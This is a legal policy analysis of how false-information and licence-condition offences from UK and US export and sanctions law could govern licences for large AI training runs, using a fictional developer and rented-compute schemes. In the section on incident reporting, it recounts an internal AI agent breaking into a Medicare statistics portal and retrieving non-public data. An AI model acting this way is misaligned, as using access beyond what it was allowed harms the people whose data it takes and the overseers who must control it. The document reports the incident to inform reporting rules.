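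The equivalent US rule, 15 CFR 764.2(g), is broader because it prohibits misleading statements and concealing a material fact, as well as false statements. It appears in *Enforcement and Protective Measures*, part of the export regulations of the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS).

The difference matters if Larkfield truthfully writes that it owns 20,000 chips but leaves out another 10,000 that it rents. A British prosecutor would have to persuade a court that the omission made the statement false, while an American official would only have to show that the statement was misleading.

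The US rule also specifies that the statement must be made to BIS or an official of any other US agency, either directly or through someone else. The two British laws don't name a recipient, so the prosecution has to use the statement's purpose to connect it to the application. If Larkfield gave false figures to a government testing institute, which passed them to the licensing authority months later, Larkfield could argue it hadn't been thinking about a licence at the time. Under the US rule, the statement only has to be connected with the licence or the export.

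BIS can impose civil penalties under this rule, whose text does not mention knowledge or recklessness, but a criminal conviction requires proof that the person acted wilfully. The British offence is wider in that respect, because a court can convict someone who was only reckless.

BIS's *Settlement Agreement* (2021) with FLIR Systems, a maker of thermal cameras, concerns statements similar to those an AI developer might make. In 2013 FLIR asked the US government to classify a new thermal sensor as a commercial product, which would free it from the stricter controls on military equipment. Officials worried that buyers would put the sensor in weapon sights. FLIR told the officials that the sensor worked only with FLIR's own camera electronics because of a "handshake" between the two, and a senior compliance employee confirmed this when BIS asked. FLIR never got the handshake to work, and later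 sold cameras without it.

FLIR had also described the sensor's focus as "commercial-only" and said the sensor was for smartphones. Its internal presentations listed other products, and its first sale of cameras containing the sensor was to a defence customer, for small drones. FLIR disclosed the false statements itself several years later, admitted the allegations, and paid $307,922. Because FLIR had asked for a classification rather than a licence, the British wording might not have covered its statements.

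### The false-information offence in the UK bill

The false-information offence in clause 19 of ControlAI's draft would require the prosecution to prove that the person intended to conceal information relevant to the government's functions under the Act. This looks narrower than a "knowingly or recklessly" test.

The bill would require a designated compute provider to report its total capacity at intervals. An employee might guess the figure because a proper count would take a week. He is probably reckless, because he knows the guess could be badly wrong, but he isn't trying to hide anything. Regulation 68's wording would cover him, but clause 19 probably would not. The two provisions differ mainly on recklessness, because if he knew the true figure and reported another, a court could readily infer that he meant to conceal the true one.

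Clause 19 is wider than regulation 68 in other ways. It covers misleading information, and destroying or altering required records to conceal something. It doesn't cover lies to an inspector, although the bill would separately punish anyone who failed, without a reasonable excuse, to give an inspector the required explanations. A false explanation might count as such a failure, but the drafters could remove the doubt by extending clause 19 to inspections.

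### Five statements in one application

Larkfield's application might contain facts, intentions and forecasts, and the false-information offence applies differently to each. The table tests five statements against the British wording.

| Larkfield's statement | Kind of statement | An offence if | Not an offence if |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has 20,000 chips | Fact | It knows that it has 30,000 | It counted carefully and got the number wrong |
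| It plans to use 3 × 10^25 FLOP | Intention | It already plans to use 6 × 10^25 | It changes its mind after getting the licence |
| Its last model completed 12% of a set of hacking tasks | Fact | It knows that the score was 34% | The scoring software had a fault that nobody suspected |
| No single employee can copy the model's parameters | Fact | It knows that the safeguard doesn't exist | It tested the safeguard and missed a flaw |
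| The new model won't be able to break into a well-defended network | Forecast | It doesn't believe this | It believes this and is wrong |

A statement of intention is false if the person doesn't have that plan when they make it. Evidence of Larkfield's real plans would be in its budgets, chip orders and internal presentations, as it was for FLIR's military plans. But Larkfield may honestly intend to stop at 3 × 10^25 FLOP, then find three weeks into the run that the model is still improving and decide to continue. Its application would have been true, so officials would need a licence condition capping the total, and the offence of breaching a condition to enforce it.

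The planned total also involves a small forecast, because Larkfield expects to use its chips at 40% of their peak speed. If its engineers manage 50%, the same chips will perform 3.75 × 10^25 FLOP in 43 days. Larkfield could still stay within the planned total by stopping early, so officials should write the cap in FLOP, not days.

Past test results are facts, but an applicant can choose which ones to report. Larkfield might have run the hacking test four times with different settings and got scores of 12%, 15%, 31% and 34%. If it reports only the 12%, the number is true, but officials will think the model is much worse at hacking than it can be. Even so, a British court might not call the statement false.

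How the offence applies to Larkfield's statement about security depends on the statement's tense. Larkfield is stating a fact if it says that a safeguard is in place, but only an intention if it says that it will build one before the run begins. In the second case, it commits no offence if it means to build the safeguard and fails. FLIR presented a feature that it was still trying to develop as though it already worked, and a busy developer that has ordered its security equipment but not yet installed it would be tempted to do the same.

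Forecasts are the hardest statements to police. Developers predict a large model's performance partly from smaller ones, and they are sometimes surprised. If Larkfield's own team had written that the new model would probably be able to break into defended networks, but Larkfield told officials the opposite, a prosecutor would have a good case. If Larkfield had no evidence either way, the prosecutor might argue that it had been reckless. But the prosecutor would first have to show that the forecast was false when Larkfield made it, and it isn't enough to show that the prediction later failed.

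So Larkfield could sincerely predict a harmless model, train a dangerous one, and commit no offence. Punishing every inaccurate forecast would be a mistake, because the threat would give every applicant a reason to forecast the worst without making capabilities easier to predict. If they all did so, officials could not use the forecasts to tell a risky run from a safe one.

### How an application form could make forecasts checkable

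It would be better to ask for the evidence behind the forecast. The form could require Larkfield to run named tests on its most capable existing model and report every result, with the date, the settings and the name of the person who ran the test. Reporting only the 12% would then be a false answer, because the form required all four results. Naming the tests also prevents a developer from avoiding bad results by choosing not to test for them.

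The form could then require Larkfield to state how it made its prediction and what the same method had predicted for its earlier models. Suppose the method had predicted a score of 10% for the last model, which scored 34% under the strongest settings. Officials could use that gap to judge how far to trust the new prediction. The false-information offence would apply to both figures because they are facts about the past. The form could also require Larkfield to attach every forecast its staff had made about the new model in the previous six months, including those its managers rejected.

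Export officials already ask for independent evidence about advanced chips. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows case-by-case review of applications to export Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China and Macau. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* summarises the certifications that exporters must make to qualify. They concern the supply of chips in the United States, third-party testing, know-your-customer checks and safeguards on remote access. BIS says the testing must take place in the United States and verify the product's performance and security.

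Unlike an H200, the new model doesn't exist yet, so a laboratory can't test it. The laboratory could repeat Larkfield's tests on the previous model, and on a smaller version of the new one if Larkfield has built it. If it got 34% where Larkfield had reported 12%, officials would have grounds to investigate before granting a licence.

A named senior employee should also sign a certificate that the answers are complete. Lawyers will want to add "to the best of my knowledge", which protects an employee who deliberately avoided learning the facts. The certificate should therefore list the inquiries the signatory made, such as which team leaders they questioned and which records they read. This list is itself a statement of fact, and it is easy to check by asking the team leaders.

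Larkfield could still be honestly wrong about the new model, but officials could judge the forecast for themselves and require tests during the run if they thought the forecast was weak.

### False reports after the licence is granted

The British offence covers information given to obtain a licence. If Larkfield already had its licence and reported using 10^25 FLOP when it had used twice as much, regulation 68(1) wouldn't apply, because Larkfield wouldn't be trying to obtain anything. A licence condition that required accurate reports might cover the false report, depending on how officials had worded it. A separate offence of knowingly or recklessly making a false report would not depend on the wording of each licence.

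The US rule already extends to the use and maintenance of export documents, and to any report filed under the regulations. BIS relied on it against ZTE, a Chinese manufacturer of telecommunications equipment. In March 2017 ZTE settled charges over illegal shipments to Iran and North Korea, and BIS suspended a seven-year denial of its export privileges on the condition that ZTE committed no further violations. BIS later activated the denial in its *Order Activating Suspended Denial Order Relating to Zhongxing Telecommunications Equipment Corporation*.

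ZTE had told officials, in letters of November 2016 and July 2017, that it had disciplined or would discipline 39 employees and officials. These assurances went uncorrected until February 2018, when BIS asked for details, including pay and bonuses. BIS then learned that ZTE had not sent the promised letters of reprimand and had paid 2016 bonuses to all but one of the employees concerned. It activated the seven-year denial that April.

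BIS also found that ZTE had broken a duty to correct its earlier statements. Under the US rule, a statement to officials remains in effect after it is made. If a material fact or intention changes, the person who made the statement must tell BIS in writing as soon as they have information from which a reasonably prudent person would know of the change. A company therefore can't excuse itself by saying that none of its managers noticed.

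A duty to correct would be very useful for AI training, because it would partly make up for the offence's weakness in dealing with forecasts. A test on day 20 of the run might show that Larkfield's model can already break into well-defended networks. Larkfield applied honestly, so it has committed no offence so far. Under a duty to correct, it would commit one if it withheld the result until day 43.

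Copying the US wording might not be enough, because a failed forecast is not clearly a change of "fact or intention". The statute should expressly mention expected capabilities. It should also specify how large a change must be to require a notice, since every training run produces small surprises and officials would learn little from hundreds of trivial notices. For example, Larkfield might have to report any test score outside its predicted range and any increase of more than 10% in the planned FLOP.

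### How to prove what a company knew

Companies know things only through their employees, and the employee who signs a form may not know that it is false. At Larkfield, the compliance officer might have seen only the 12% score and signed the application honestly, while an engineer who had seen the 34% score never saw the application.

This sort of arrangement long protected large companies in English law. HSF Kramer's *Corporate criminal liability* explains that a company was guilty only if someone who represented its "directing mind and will" had committed the offence. Parliament relaxed the rule for economic crimes in 2023 and for all other crimes in 2026. Since 29 June 2026, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke, a company commits an offence whenever a senior manager commits one while acting within the actual or apparent scope of their authority.

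Whether someone is a senior manager depends more on their work than their job title. Withers' *Crime and Policing Act 2026* explains that the term is likely to cover anyone with a significant role in deciding how to run a substantial part of the organisation. Larkfield's head of model testing might well qualify, but the engineer probably wouldn't. Larkfield could be guilty if the engineer had told the head of testing about the 34% and the head had still supplied the 12% for the form as the only result. It probably would not be guilty if the engineer had told nobody.

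This gives a company some reason to keep bad news from its senior managers. The US export regulations address this by defining knowledge broadly. According to BIS's order against ZTE, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability that something is true, and officials can infer knowledge when a person has wilfully avoided the facts. In Britain, recklessness would cover some of the same behaviour. A head of testing who told the engineers not to send any more hacking results before the application went in would struggle to deny knowing about the risk.

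The US rule also covers false statements that an innocent person passes on. Between 2014 and 2016, ZTE made false statements to investigators through outside lawyers who didn't know the statements were false. An AI developer would probably use outside lawyers and testing firms for its application. The statute should make clear that a person who submits false information through an honest intermediary has still provided it.

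ControlAI's draft would put more pressure on individuals by treating anyone partly responsible for a company's offence as having committed it too. Individuals could defend themselves by showing that they did not intend to take part, could not reasonably have known, and took all reasonable steps to avoid taking part. A head of testing would then have good reason to question the information in the application. But a junior engineer who had contributed one table to it might have to prove all three points, which seems harsh.

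Prosecutors will also need the company's records, which it may try to destroy. In early 2016, ZTE set up a team to destroy or sanitise documents about its recent business with Iran, and each member faced a penalty of a million yuan (about $150,000) for telling anyone. ControlAI's draft would let the Home Secretary order a company to preserve its data and systems. For Larkfield, such an order should cover staff messages and test logs, since they would show who had seen the 34% figure.

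ZTE argued that lying would have been irrational, because it would have risked a ruinous penalty to avoid sending some letters and cutting some bonuses. BIS replied that ZTE's reasons were irrelevant to whether the statements were false. Motive might matter more in a criminal trial, because a jury deciding whether Larkfield lied or made a mistake would ask what it stood to gain.

### What a void licence achieves

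Regulation 68(3) makes a trade licence void from the time of issue if someone committed the false-information offence to obtain it, much as article 37 does for export licences.

Regulation 67 of *The Russia (Sanctions) (EU Exit) Regulations 2019*, which creates the same offences for Treasury licences covering financial sanctions, has no such rule, so a Treasury licence obtained by lying presumably stays in force until officials revoke it. This may be meant to protect banks, which would otherwise risk making an unlawful payment every time they relied on a customer's licence.

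For AI, voiding a licence would be most useful while training was under way. If officials learned on day 10 that Larkfield had lied about its security, the run would already be unlawful, and they could order Larkfield to stop without having to find a breach of a licence condition. If they learned of the lie after day 43, they could prosecute Larkfield for unlicensed training as well as for the lie, but the model would already exist.

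Voiding the licence would not by itself stop Larkfield from using the model. Unlike an exporter who has already shipped the goods, Larkfield still has the parameters and can copy them. If the law prohibits only unlicensed training, Larkfield's offence ended when the run did. The legislature would also have to prohibit using, selling or sharing a model trained without a valid licence, or let a court order its forfeiture.

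The rule could also hurt people who had done nothing wrong. If the chip supplier lied to help Larkfield's application, regulation 68's wording would void Larkfield's licence even though Larkfield believed the figure. Whether Larkfield was then guilty of unlicensed training would depend on the mental element of that offence. A hospital that relied on Larkfield's model might have to stop using it because of the supplier's lie.

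Larkfield's licence would still be valid if it had sincerely predicted a harmless model and produced a dangerous one. Both British rules void a licence only if someone has committed the offence, which requires knowledge or recklessness. Officials would therefore need a power to suspend or revoke the licence whether or not anyone was at fault.

An automatic rule might also discourage developers from admitting that they gave false information. If Larkfield's auditors found a month after the run that the head of testing had lied, telling the authorities would turn the whole run into unlicensed training, so Larkfield might prefer to say nothing.

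The US government took a more flexible approach with FLIR. After the company disclosed its false statements, officials reviewed the sensor's classification and upheld it in December 2018, although they still had concerns about what FLIR had told them. An AI law could similarly let officials reconsider the application using accurate information, and void the licence only if they would have refused it. This would be fairer to a company that had come forward. But Larkfield's run cost about $37 million in chip time, and officials might be reluctant to waste that money by voiding the licence once the model was working. A developer that expected such reluctance could lie in its application and confess only after training the model.

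## When is breaking a licence condition an offence?

The condition offence covers what a licence holder does after officials grant the licence. A developer that applied honestly can still exceed its FLOP cap or skip a test during training. How well the offence works depends mostly on how officials word the conditions.

### Four versions of the offence

Under regulation 68(2) of *The Russia (Sanctions) (EU Exit) Regulations 2019*, anyone who "purports to act under the authority of a trade licence" but fails to comply with any of its conditions commits an offence. Regulation 68(2) contains no mental element and no defence.

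The word "purports" matters if the licence turns out to be void. If Larkfield had lied to get its licence, it would still have claimed to be acting under it, so it could still be guilty of breaking a condition. Article 38 of the Export Control Order instead applies to a person "having acted under the authority of a licence". It is harder to argue that someone acted under the authority of a licence that never legally existed, so a prosecutor would probably charge that person with exporting without a licence.

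Article 38 doesn't mention a mental element either, but it has one exception. An exporter commits no offence if officials changed the licence after the exporter had completed the authorised act, and its conduct would have complied with the old terms. Without this exception, officials could turn a lawful export into a crime a year later by requiring records that the exporter had already thrown away.

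A Treasury sanctions order from 2005 protects licence holders slightly differently, giving them a defence if they prove that the Treasury modified the condition, without their consent, after they had done what the licence authorised. Suppose Larkfield finishes its run and asks to move the model to another data centre. Officials agree, on condition that it files weekly security reports, and it then misses one. Under the 2005 wording it has no defence, because it consented to the change. Under article 38 it could argue that the exception covers even reports it had agreed to file. The older wording seems better here, and it isn't unfair to make a licence holder prove when the condition changed and that it didn't consent, since a couple of dated letters would be enough.

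The American rule, 15 CFR 764.2(a) in BIS's *Part 764*, is much broader. It forbids anyone to do anything prohibited by the export laws or a licence issued under them, or to fail to do anything they require. Breaking a condition and exporting without a licence therefore violate the same provision. The rule states no mental element or defence but, as with false statements to BIS, a criminal conviction requires proof of wilfulness and a civil penalty doesn't. None of the British provisions makes this distinction between criminal and civil liability.

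### Whether the holder must know about the breach

An English court may require a mental element even when the text of an offence doesn't mention one. *Pwr (Appellant) v Director of Public Prosecutions (Respondent)* (Arden, Hamblen and Burrows, 2022) sets out the UK Supreme Court's rule. Judges presume that Parliament did not intend to punish people who were in no way to blame, unless the statute excludes a mental element expressly or by an implication that is "compellingly clear". To decide that, they look at the statute's language, the nature of the offence and the harm Parliament wanted to prevent.

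In the leading case, *Sweet v Parsley*, a woman sublet a house without knowing that her tenants smoked cannabis there. She was convicted of managing premises used for smoking cannabis, but the House of Lords read a requirement of knowledge into the offence and quashed her conviction.

In *Pwr*, the UK Supreme Court ruled against three men who had carried flags of the PKK, a banned Kurdish organisation, at a demonstration in London. It held that the prosecution had to prove that each man knew he was carrying a flag, but nothing more about his state of mind. This is strict liability, under which a person can be guilty without knowing the fact that makes the conduct criminal. The UKSC Blog reports that, in a case on the slaughter of animals, the court held that prosecutors need not even prove that the business had been negligent.

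If a court read the condition offence the same way, Larkfield would be guilty if it knew it was training a model, even if it did not know the run had passed its cap. This would be so even if a faulty meter had undercounted the compute and nobody had reason to suspect the fault.

It isn't obvious whether a court would require proof of fault under regulation 68(2). The false-information offence in regulation 68(1) contains the words "knowingly or recklessly", and their absence from 68(2) suggests that the drafters left them out on purpose. Licence holders also have their conditions in writing and can organise their work around them. However, the offence covers "any condition", including trivial ones, and a breach of the very similar article 38 can lead to two years in prison. A court would hesitate to imprison an engineer for a breach caused by a faulty meter, and might therefore require proof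 of fault.

An AI statute should therefore settle the question itself. Requiring proof of knowledge would favour a developer that measured its runs badly, and strict liability would punish even a careful one. A compromise is to convict the licence holder unless it took reasonable steps to comply. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, an Australian government review recommended considering a similar "failure to prevent" offence for developers that don't take reasonable steps to prevent harm by their AI models. It would be fair to expect Larkfield to show when it last calibrated its meter, because nobody else has the records.

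### Breaking a condition and acting outside the licence

Regulation 66 of *The Russia (Sanctions) (EU Exit) Regulations 2019*, as it stood until May 2024, required every licence to specify the acts it authorised and allowed it to contain conditions. A holder breaks a condition if it does the authorised act in a way the conditions don't allow, but if it does some other act, it breaks the underlying prohibition because the licence doesn't protect it.

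Under BIS's *Part 750*, a licence covers only the items, uses and parties described in the application, and conditions may narrow it further. Suppose Larkfield described a general-purpose language model in its application but used the chips to train a model for designing viruses. That run would be unlicensed even if Larkfield kept to every condition in the licence.

HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), which enforces British export controls, treats exporting without a licence and breaching a licence condition as separate offences, even when they occur together. *NTE 2025/05* (2025) describes a settlement for exporting dual-use goods without a licence and for breaching a licence condition by not declaring the licence to customs. HMRC treated the unlicensed exports as offences under the dual-use regulation and the failure to declare as an offence under article 38.

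The charge affects what happens to the model as well as the likely sentence. If Larkfield skips a test, it still holds a valid licence, and officials can let it do the test and carry on. If the run was unlicensed and the legislature has banned the use of models from such runs, the model may be unlawful to use or sell.

A cap on FLOP could go in the licence's authorisation or in its conditions. If the licence authorises "a run of up to 3 × 10^25 FLOP", any training beyond that figure is unlicensed. If it authorises the run and adds a condition that the holder must not exceed 3 × 10^25, exceeding that figure breaks a condition. Officials could use both, with a condition at 3 × 10^25 and an outer limit on the authorised run at 4.5 × 10^25. Larkfield would have to train for another three weeks after passing the first limit to reach the second, which it could hardly do by accident.

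The statute should also say what happens when the same act breaks two laws. Better Regulation's *Regulation 66 Trade* reproduces one such rule from sanctions law. If an act would be an offence under both the sanctions and the Export Control Order, the person does not commit the offence under the Order. Larkfield might need the same protection if sending its model abroad broke both its training licence and export law.

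### Six conditions for Larkfield's run

Suppose that the licensing authority sends Larkfield these draft conditions:

| Subject | Draft condition |
|---|---|
| FLOP cap | Use no more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP, counted by the method in the licence |
| Tests | Run the named tests each time the total grows by 5 × 10^24 FLOP, and send in every result within 48 hours |
| Stop rule | If the model completes 30% or more of the hacking tasks in any test, pause training within six hours and do not resume without written consent |
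| Security | Keep the parameters only on the listed machines, and make no copy unless two named employees approve it |
| Transfer | Give nobody else the parameters, or any means of reconstructing them, without written consent |
| Incidents | Report any listed incident within 72 hours |

The FLOP cap is clear only if the counting method specifies which computation counts. Training runs crash and engineers restart them from an earlier point, so the method must specify whether the lost work counts. It must also cover small trial runs and computation that produces training data. The total also depends on utilisation, which developers can only estimate, so Larkfield could measure honestly and still slightly exceed the cap.

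For a similar problem, BIS lets an exporter exceed the total dollar value on its licence by up to 10%, but not ship more items than the licence allows. The distinction makes sense because prices change, whereas items are easy to count. A FLOP total is more like a price, so it would be fair to give Larkfield the same 10%, or about four days of training. Developers would come to treat the limit plus 10% as the real cap, so officials should set the limit with that in mind.

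At Larkfield's speed, a test would fall due about once a week. Tying the tests to FLOP is better than naming dates, because no new test falls due while the run is stopped for repairs, and tests come sooner if it speeds up. Officials can easily check whether each result arrived, and Larkfield controls whether it runs the tests, so the condition is mostly a fair basis for prosecution. But the settings affect the score, so the condition must fix them too. It should also let Larkfield pause the run if the testing software fails, so that a software fault doesn't put it in breach.

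The score that triggers the stop rule depends partly on luck. If the test has 100 tasks and the model would succeed at 27% of such tasks in the long run, it will score 30 or more over a quarter of the time. The rule is still fair, because the offence is failing to pause after a high score, which Larkfield can always avoid. Because the rule covers a score "in any test", Larkfield can't escape the pause by repeating the test until the model scores 29. But the rule also gives Larkfield a strong reason to want low scores, so an outside laboratory should run the test, or at least choose the tasks.

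A court can apply the stop rule by looking at a score and a time. Officials might prefer a simpler condition, that the holder must "keep risk acceptable". Unlike the stop rule, it would cover dangers that nobody had thought to test for. But under that condition, if the model scored 28% on day 20, neither Larkfield nor the authority could say whether carrying on was a crime, and if something later went wrong, a jury would judge the decision with hindsight.

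British courts do convict employers under a fairly open health and safety standard, the duty to protect workers so far as is reasonably practicable. But courts can compare an employer with thousands of similar workplaces, whereas very few companies carry out training runs of Larkfield's size, and their methods change every year. It would be better to let officials order a specific step when they judge a risk unacceptable, and to prosecute a developer that ignores the order.

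For security, the draft lists steps that Larkfield controls, and logs of access and copying could be used to check whether it took them. A condition to "prevent theft of the parameters" would be clear, but it could make Larkfield a criminal if a foreign intelligence service broke into its systems despite every reasonable precaution. The drawback of a list is that Larkfield could follow all of it and still have a weakness that it doesn't mention. Some of the listed machines may also belong to another company. BIS makes a licence holder tell other parties in writing which conditions apply to them, and some licences require written acknowledgements. A technician at Larkfield's data centre should know about the two-person rule before he copies a disk.

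The transfer condition would be the easiest to enforce in court, since a company rarely gives away its parameters by accident. But its wording is too broad. Developers can train an imitation of a model on its answers, so "any means of reconstructing them" might cover ordinary paid access to the model. The condition should cover only the parameters, and specify whether storing them on rented servers counts as a transfer. A separate clause should restrict transfers of the licence itself, as BIS does by requiring exporters to get prior written approval. Otherwise, a company that officials would have rejected could buy Larkfield's licence along with its chips.

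The incident condition is clear about what Larkfield must report, assuming the list is precise, but it doesn't specify when the 72 hours begin.

### When the reporting clock starts

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline of an Australian case, based on documents tabled in parliament. On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after a review covering billions of agent runs. The company told Services Australia, which is responsible for Medicare, by email on 10 September. OpenAI said its review had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

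OpenAI had no licence condition to break. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules*, both companies acknowledged that they could decide for themselves whether to notify the authorities. Applying the 72-hour draft to OpenAI's dates gives these deadlines:

| When the clock starts | Deadline | How late the email of 10 September was |
|---|---|---|
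| When the incident happens | 22 June | 80 days |
| When the company discovers it | 15 August at the latest | At least 26 days |

If the reporting period starts at the incident, the company misses the deadline about seven weeks before its security team documents the breach. Under strict liability, it would be guilty of failing to report something it didn't know about. Starting the period at discovery avoids this, but gives the company a reason not to look for incidents, which is already expensive. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI was spending more than US$500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data for further incidents.

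The licence should therefore count the reporting deadline from the discovery of an incident, and separately require Larkfield to look for incidents. For example, Larkfield might have to review its agents' logs within 14 days. An incident on 19 June would then be found by 3 July and reported to the authority by 6 July. Larkfield would break the review condition if it skipped the review, but not if it searched properly and missed an incident.

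"Discovery" also needs a definition. Sam Altman didn't mention the breach when he met Australia's deputy prime minister in early September. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the inquiry that Altman hadn't known about it, although others in the company had. The clock should start when anyone on Larkfield's security or testing staff first records a suspected incident, and Larkfield should have to keep those records, with timestamps.

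Kwon said OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts, but now thought it better to give partial information sooner. BIS already accepts partial information from exporters who voluntarily disclose significant violations. The exporters send a brief first notice as soon as possible and normally have 180 days to complete the full account. That is far too long for AI incidents, but the same two steps would work with 72 hours for the notice and perhaps three weeks for the full account.

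The licence should also say where to send the report. OpenAI wrote to an address meant for tip-offs from the public, and Services Australia's staff didn't see the email for almost 36 hours. The Prime Minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email was sent.

Australia now plans to make reporting compulsory. Reuters reports in *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* that the government will introduce a bill in 2027. The plan includes penalties for companies that do not "rapidly" notify the government of cyber incidents. Unless the bill defines "rapidly" as a number of hours from a stated starting point, a company and a prosecutor could disagree about whether a notification was late.

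### Changing or suspending the licence during a run

The sanctions version of regulation 66 let officials vary, revoke or suspend a licence at any time, provided they gave a named holder written notice. BIS may do the same without notice, and can order the return or unloading of goods already in transit.

A training run takes weeks, so officials may well want to change its conditions before it ends. By the end of day 20, Larkfield has used about 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP. If officials then cut the cap to 1.2 × 10^25 because of a worrying test result, Larkfield is already over the new limit when it receives notice. The exception in article 38 might not help, because it protects a holder only if the change came after the authorised act was complete, and the run still has more than three weeks to go. Larkfield could argue that each day's training was a separate, completed act, but it shouldn't have to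 depend on that argument. The statute should provide that a change applies only to what the holder does after receiving notice, and should allow enough time to comply.

Suspension is technically easy, because developers regularly save copies of the parameters and can restart from the latest one. But at $1.80 an hour per chip, Larkfield's 20,000 chips cost $864,000 a day even when idle, so a three-week suspension would cost about $18 million, nearly half the price of the whole run. Larkfield might find other work for the chips in the meantime, but a suspension based on one test score should still expire after a few days unless officials confirm it with better evidence.

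Continuing to train after a suspension would break the ban on unlicensed training, since no licence would be in force. If the suspension took effect while the notice lay unread, as OpenAI's email did for 36 hours, Larkfield would be training unlawfully without knowing it. The licence should therefore name a contact who is on duty day and night, and give Larkfield six hours from delivery of the notice to save its work and stop.

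Some conditions need to outlast the run, especially those on security and transfer. Under BIS rules, many licence conditions stop binding exporters once the goods no longer need a licence. If an AI law copied this rule and the authority later raised its compute threshold above 3 × 10^25 FLOP, Larkfield could stop guarding its model. That might be reasonable if such models had become harmless, but the authority should decide separately whether to lift the security conditions.

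### The objection that officials would be writing criminal law

Parliament normally decides what is a crime. Under regulation 68(2) or article 38, it has approved an offence of breaking "any condition", but an official writes the conditions later, perhaps in a letter to a single company. If the official requires the company to file a weekly form, failing to file it becomes a crime that no legislator has considered.

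HMRC enforces duties of this kind. *Notice to exporters 2026/17* (2026) records that Airbus Operations paid £6,409,388 for offences under article 38. Most were failures to keep accurate records or registers, and one was a breach of an individual licence. Squire Patton Boggs' *Airbus Operations Limited* points out that the published material identifies no unlicensed export or diversion of goods. Good records may be the only way for officials to learn where controlled technology has gone, but the case shows that adding a record-keeping condition to a licence creates a criminal duty with real consequences.

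Publishing standard conditions would answer much of the objection. Article 38 already covers some duties written into the Order, including the record-keeping rules that Airbus broke, and these are the same for every exporter who uses the licences concerned. An AI authority could consult on standard wording for the cap, the tests and the ban on transfers, leaving blanks for the numbers, but it couldn't publish every detail of a developer's security without helping thieves. The statute could make it a crime to break a standard condition and only a civil matter to break one written for a single company, but some of the most important security conditions would then carry the weaker sanction.

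Developers should also be able to appeal. When BIS intends to refuse an application, it must give the legal basis, its specific concerns as far as security allows, and any changes that would make it reconsider. The applicant has 20 days to respond, and 45 days to appeal once the refusal is final. Larkfield's run takes 43 days, so a similar timetable would be too slow for a condition that officials imposed halfway through. Larkfield should be able to challenge the original conditions before the run starts. A tribunal would have to rule on later changes within days, and Larkfield would have to comply with them in the meantime.

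The third reply is to use civil penalties for lesser breaches, as BIS does. Britain gets a similar result through compound settlements, in which a company pays HMRC instead of facing prosecution. *NTE 2025/08* (2025) says that HMRC doesn't use them when there is evidence that a business intentionally tried to evade controls. *Notice to exporters 2024/08* (2024) lists a settlement of only £12,700 for a breach of licence conditions. The drawback of these settlements is that no court considers what the condition meant. The Airbus notice doesn't describe the condition that the company broke in its individual licence, so other exporters can't learn from the mistake. An AI authority should publish the condition and the facts each time, leaving out anything that would help an attacker.

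With civil penalties available, the authority could fine Larkfield for sending a test result a day late and prosecute it for continuing to train after the stop rule applied. The Australian review also recommended considering criminal penalties for "egregious regulatory non-compliance". Courts would find that phrase as hard to apply as "keep risk acceptable", so a statute should list the breaches that are offences. The list would include knowingly training past a cap or a stop rule, and knowingly handing over the parameters or concealing an incident.

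## Can access to rented chips be licensed?

AI developers often rent their chips because building a large data centre is expensive. A government can license this renting. The United States began to do so in November 2026, when it required a licence to supply large amounts of overseas computing power to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries.

A training licence needs a trigger other than the customer's country, since a dangerous run could come from a customer anywhere. The most promising design requires the provider to check that its customer holds a training licence. This depends on customers telling providers the truth, but existing offences for giving false information mostly cover lies to the state.

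### How renting differs from buying

An export licence controls goods before they leave a country. The exporter names the buyer, and customs officers can hold the shipment. But if the buyer is a data centre in Malaysia, its chips might serve a local bank in the morning and a foreign AI developer that evening. The developer sends its code and data over the internet and downloads a finished model, while the chips stay in Malaysia.

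Companies in China have made heavy use of chips rented abroad. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that US controls stopped them buying the most advanced chips, but that they could apparently still rent time on the same chips in other countries. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became regular top-ten importers of AI chips. Smuggling into China probably accounts for some of those imports, but companies had less reason to smuggle chips when renting them seemed to be legal.

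A provider also knows less than most exporters about how its product will be used. The maker of a thermal camera knows roughly what the camera is for, but the same 20,000 chips can train a language model, forecast the weather or run a finished chatbot. The provider can measure how much computing a customer uses, but it mostly has to take the customer's word about the purpose.

### Three ways to license rented compute

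Suppose Larkfield, the fictional developer, rents all 20,000 of its chips. A legislature could require the provider to be licensed, require Larkfield to be licensed, or require Larkfield to be licensed and the provider to check that it is.

| Design | Who applies to the state | What the provider must do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider licence | The company that rents out the chips | Meet its licence conditions, such as keeping records of customers | Officials approve the data centre without ever considering Larkfield's run |
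| Customer licence | Larkfield | Nothing | Nobody may notice a customer that never applies |
| Licence check | Larkfield | See a valid training licence before supplying compute above a threshold | The provider has to know when a customer passes the threshold |

ControlAI's compute licence is a provider licence. A few large companies own most of the hardware, so officials would have few licence holders to supervise. But a provider with a spotless record could still rent its chips to a reckless developer.

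A customer licence puts the duty on the company that makes the training decisions. If Larkfield lies in its application, it lies directly to officials, so the ordinary false-information offence applies. But an unlicensed developer could rent chips as easily as a licensed one.

The licence check deals with this by requiring the provider to refuse unlicensed runs. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), an early and detailed case for giving compute providers such duties, lists denying access to unlicensed developers as one way a provider could enforce the law. Like a pharmacist checking a prescription, the provider would check only that a licence existed and covered this customer and this amount of compute. It wouldn't have to judge whether Larkfield's run was safe.

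The licensing authority should let providers look up developers' licences online, because a paper copy might be forged or officials might have suspended the licence the day before. The legislature could then make this check a condition of the provider's own licence. A provider that rented 20,000 chips to an unlicensed developer would commit the offence of breaching a licence condition. It should have a defence if it checked the licence properly and the licence later turned out to be void because the developer had lied to get it.

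### How a provider could apply the threshold

If the law requires a licence above 10^25 FLOP, a provider can't apply that threshold directly, because the total depends on utilisation, which the customer measures.

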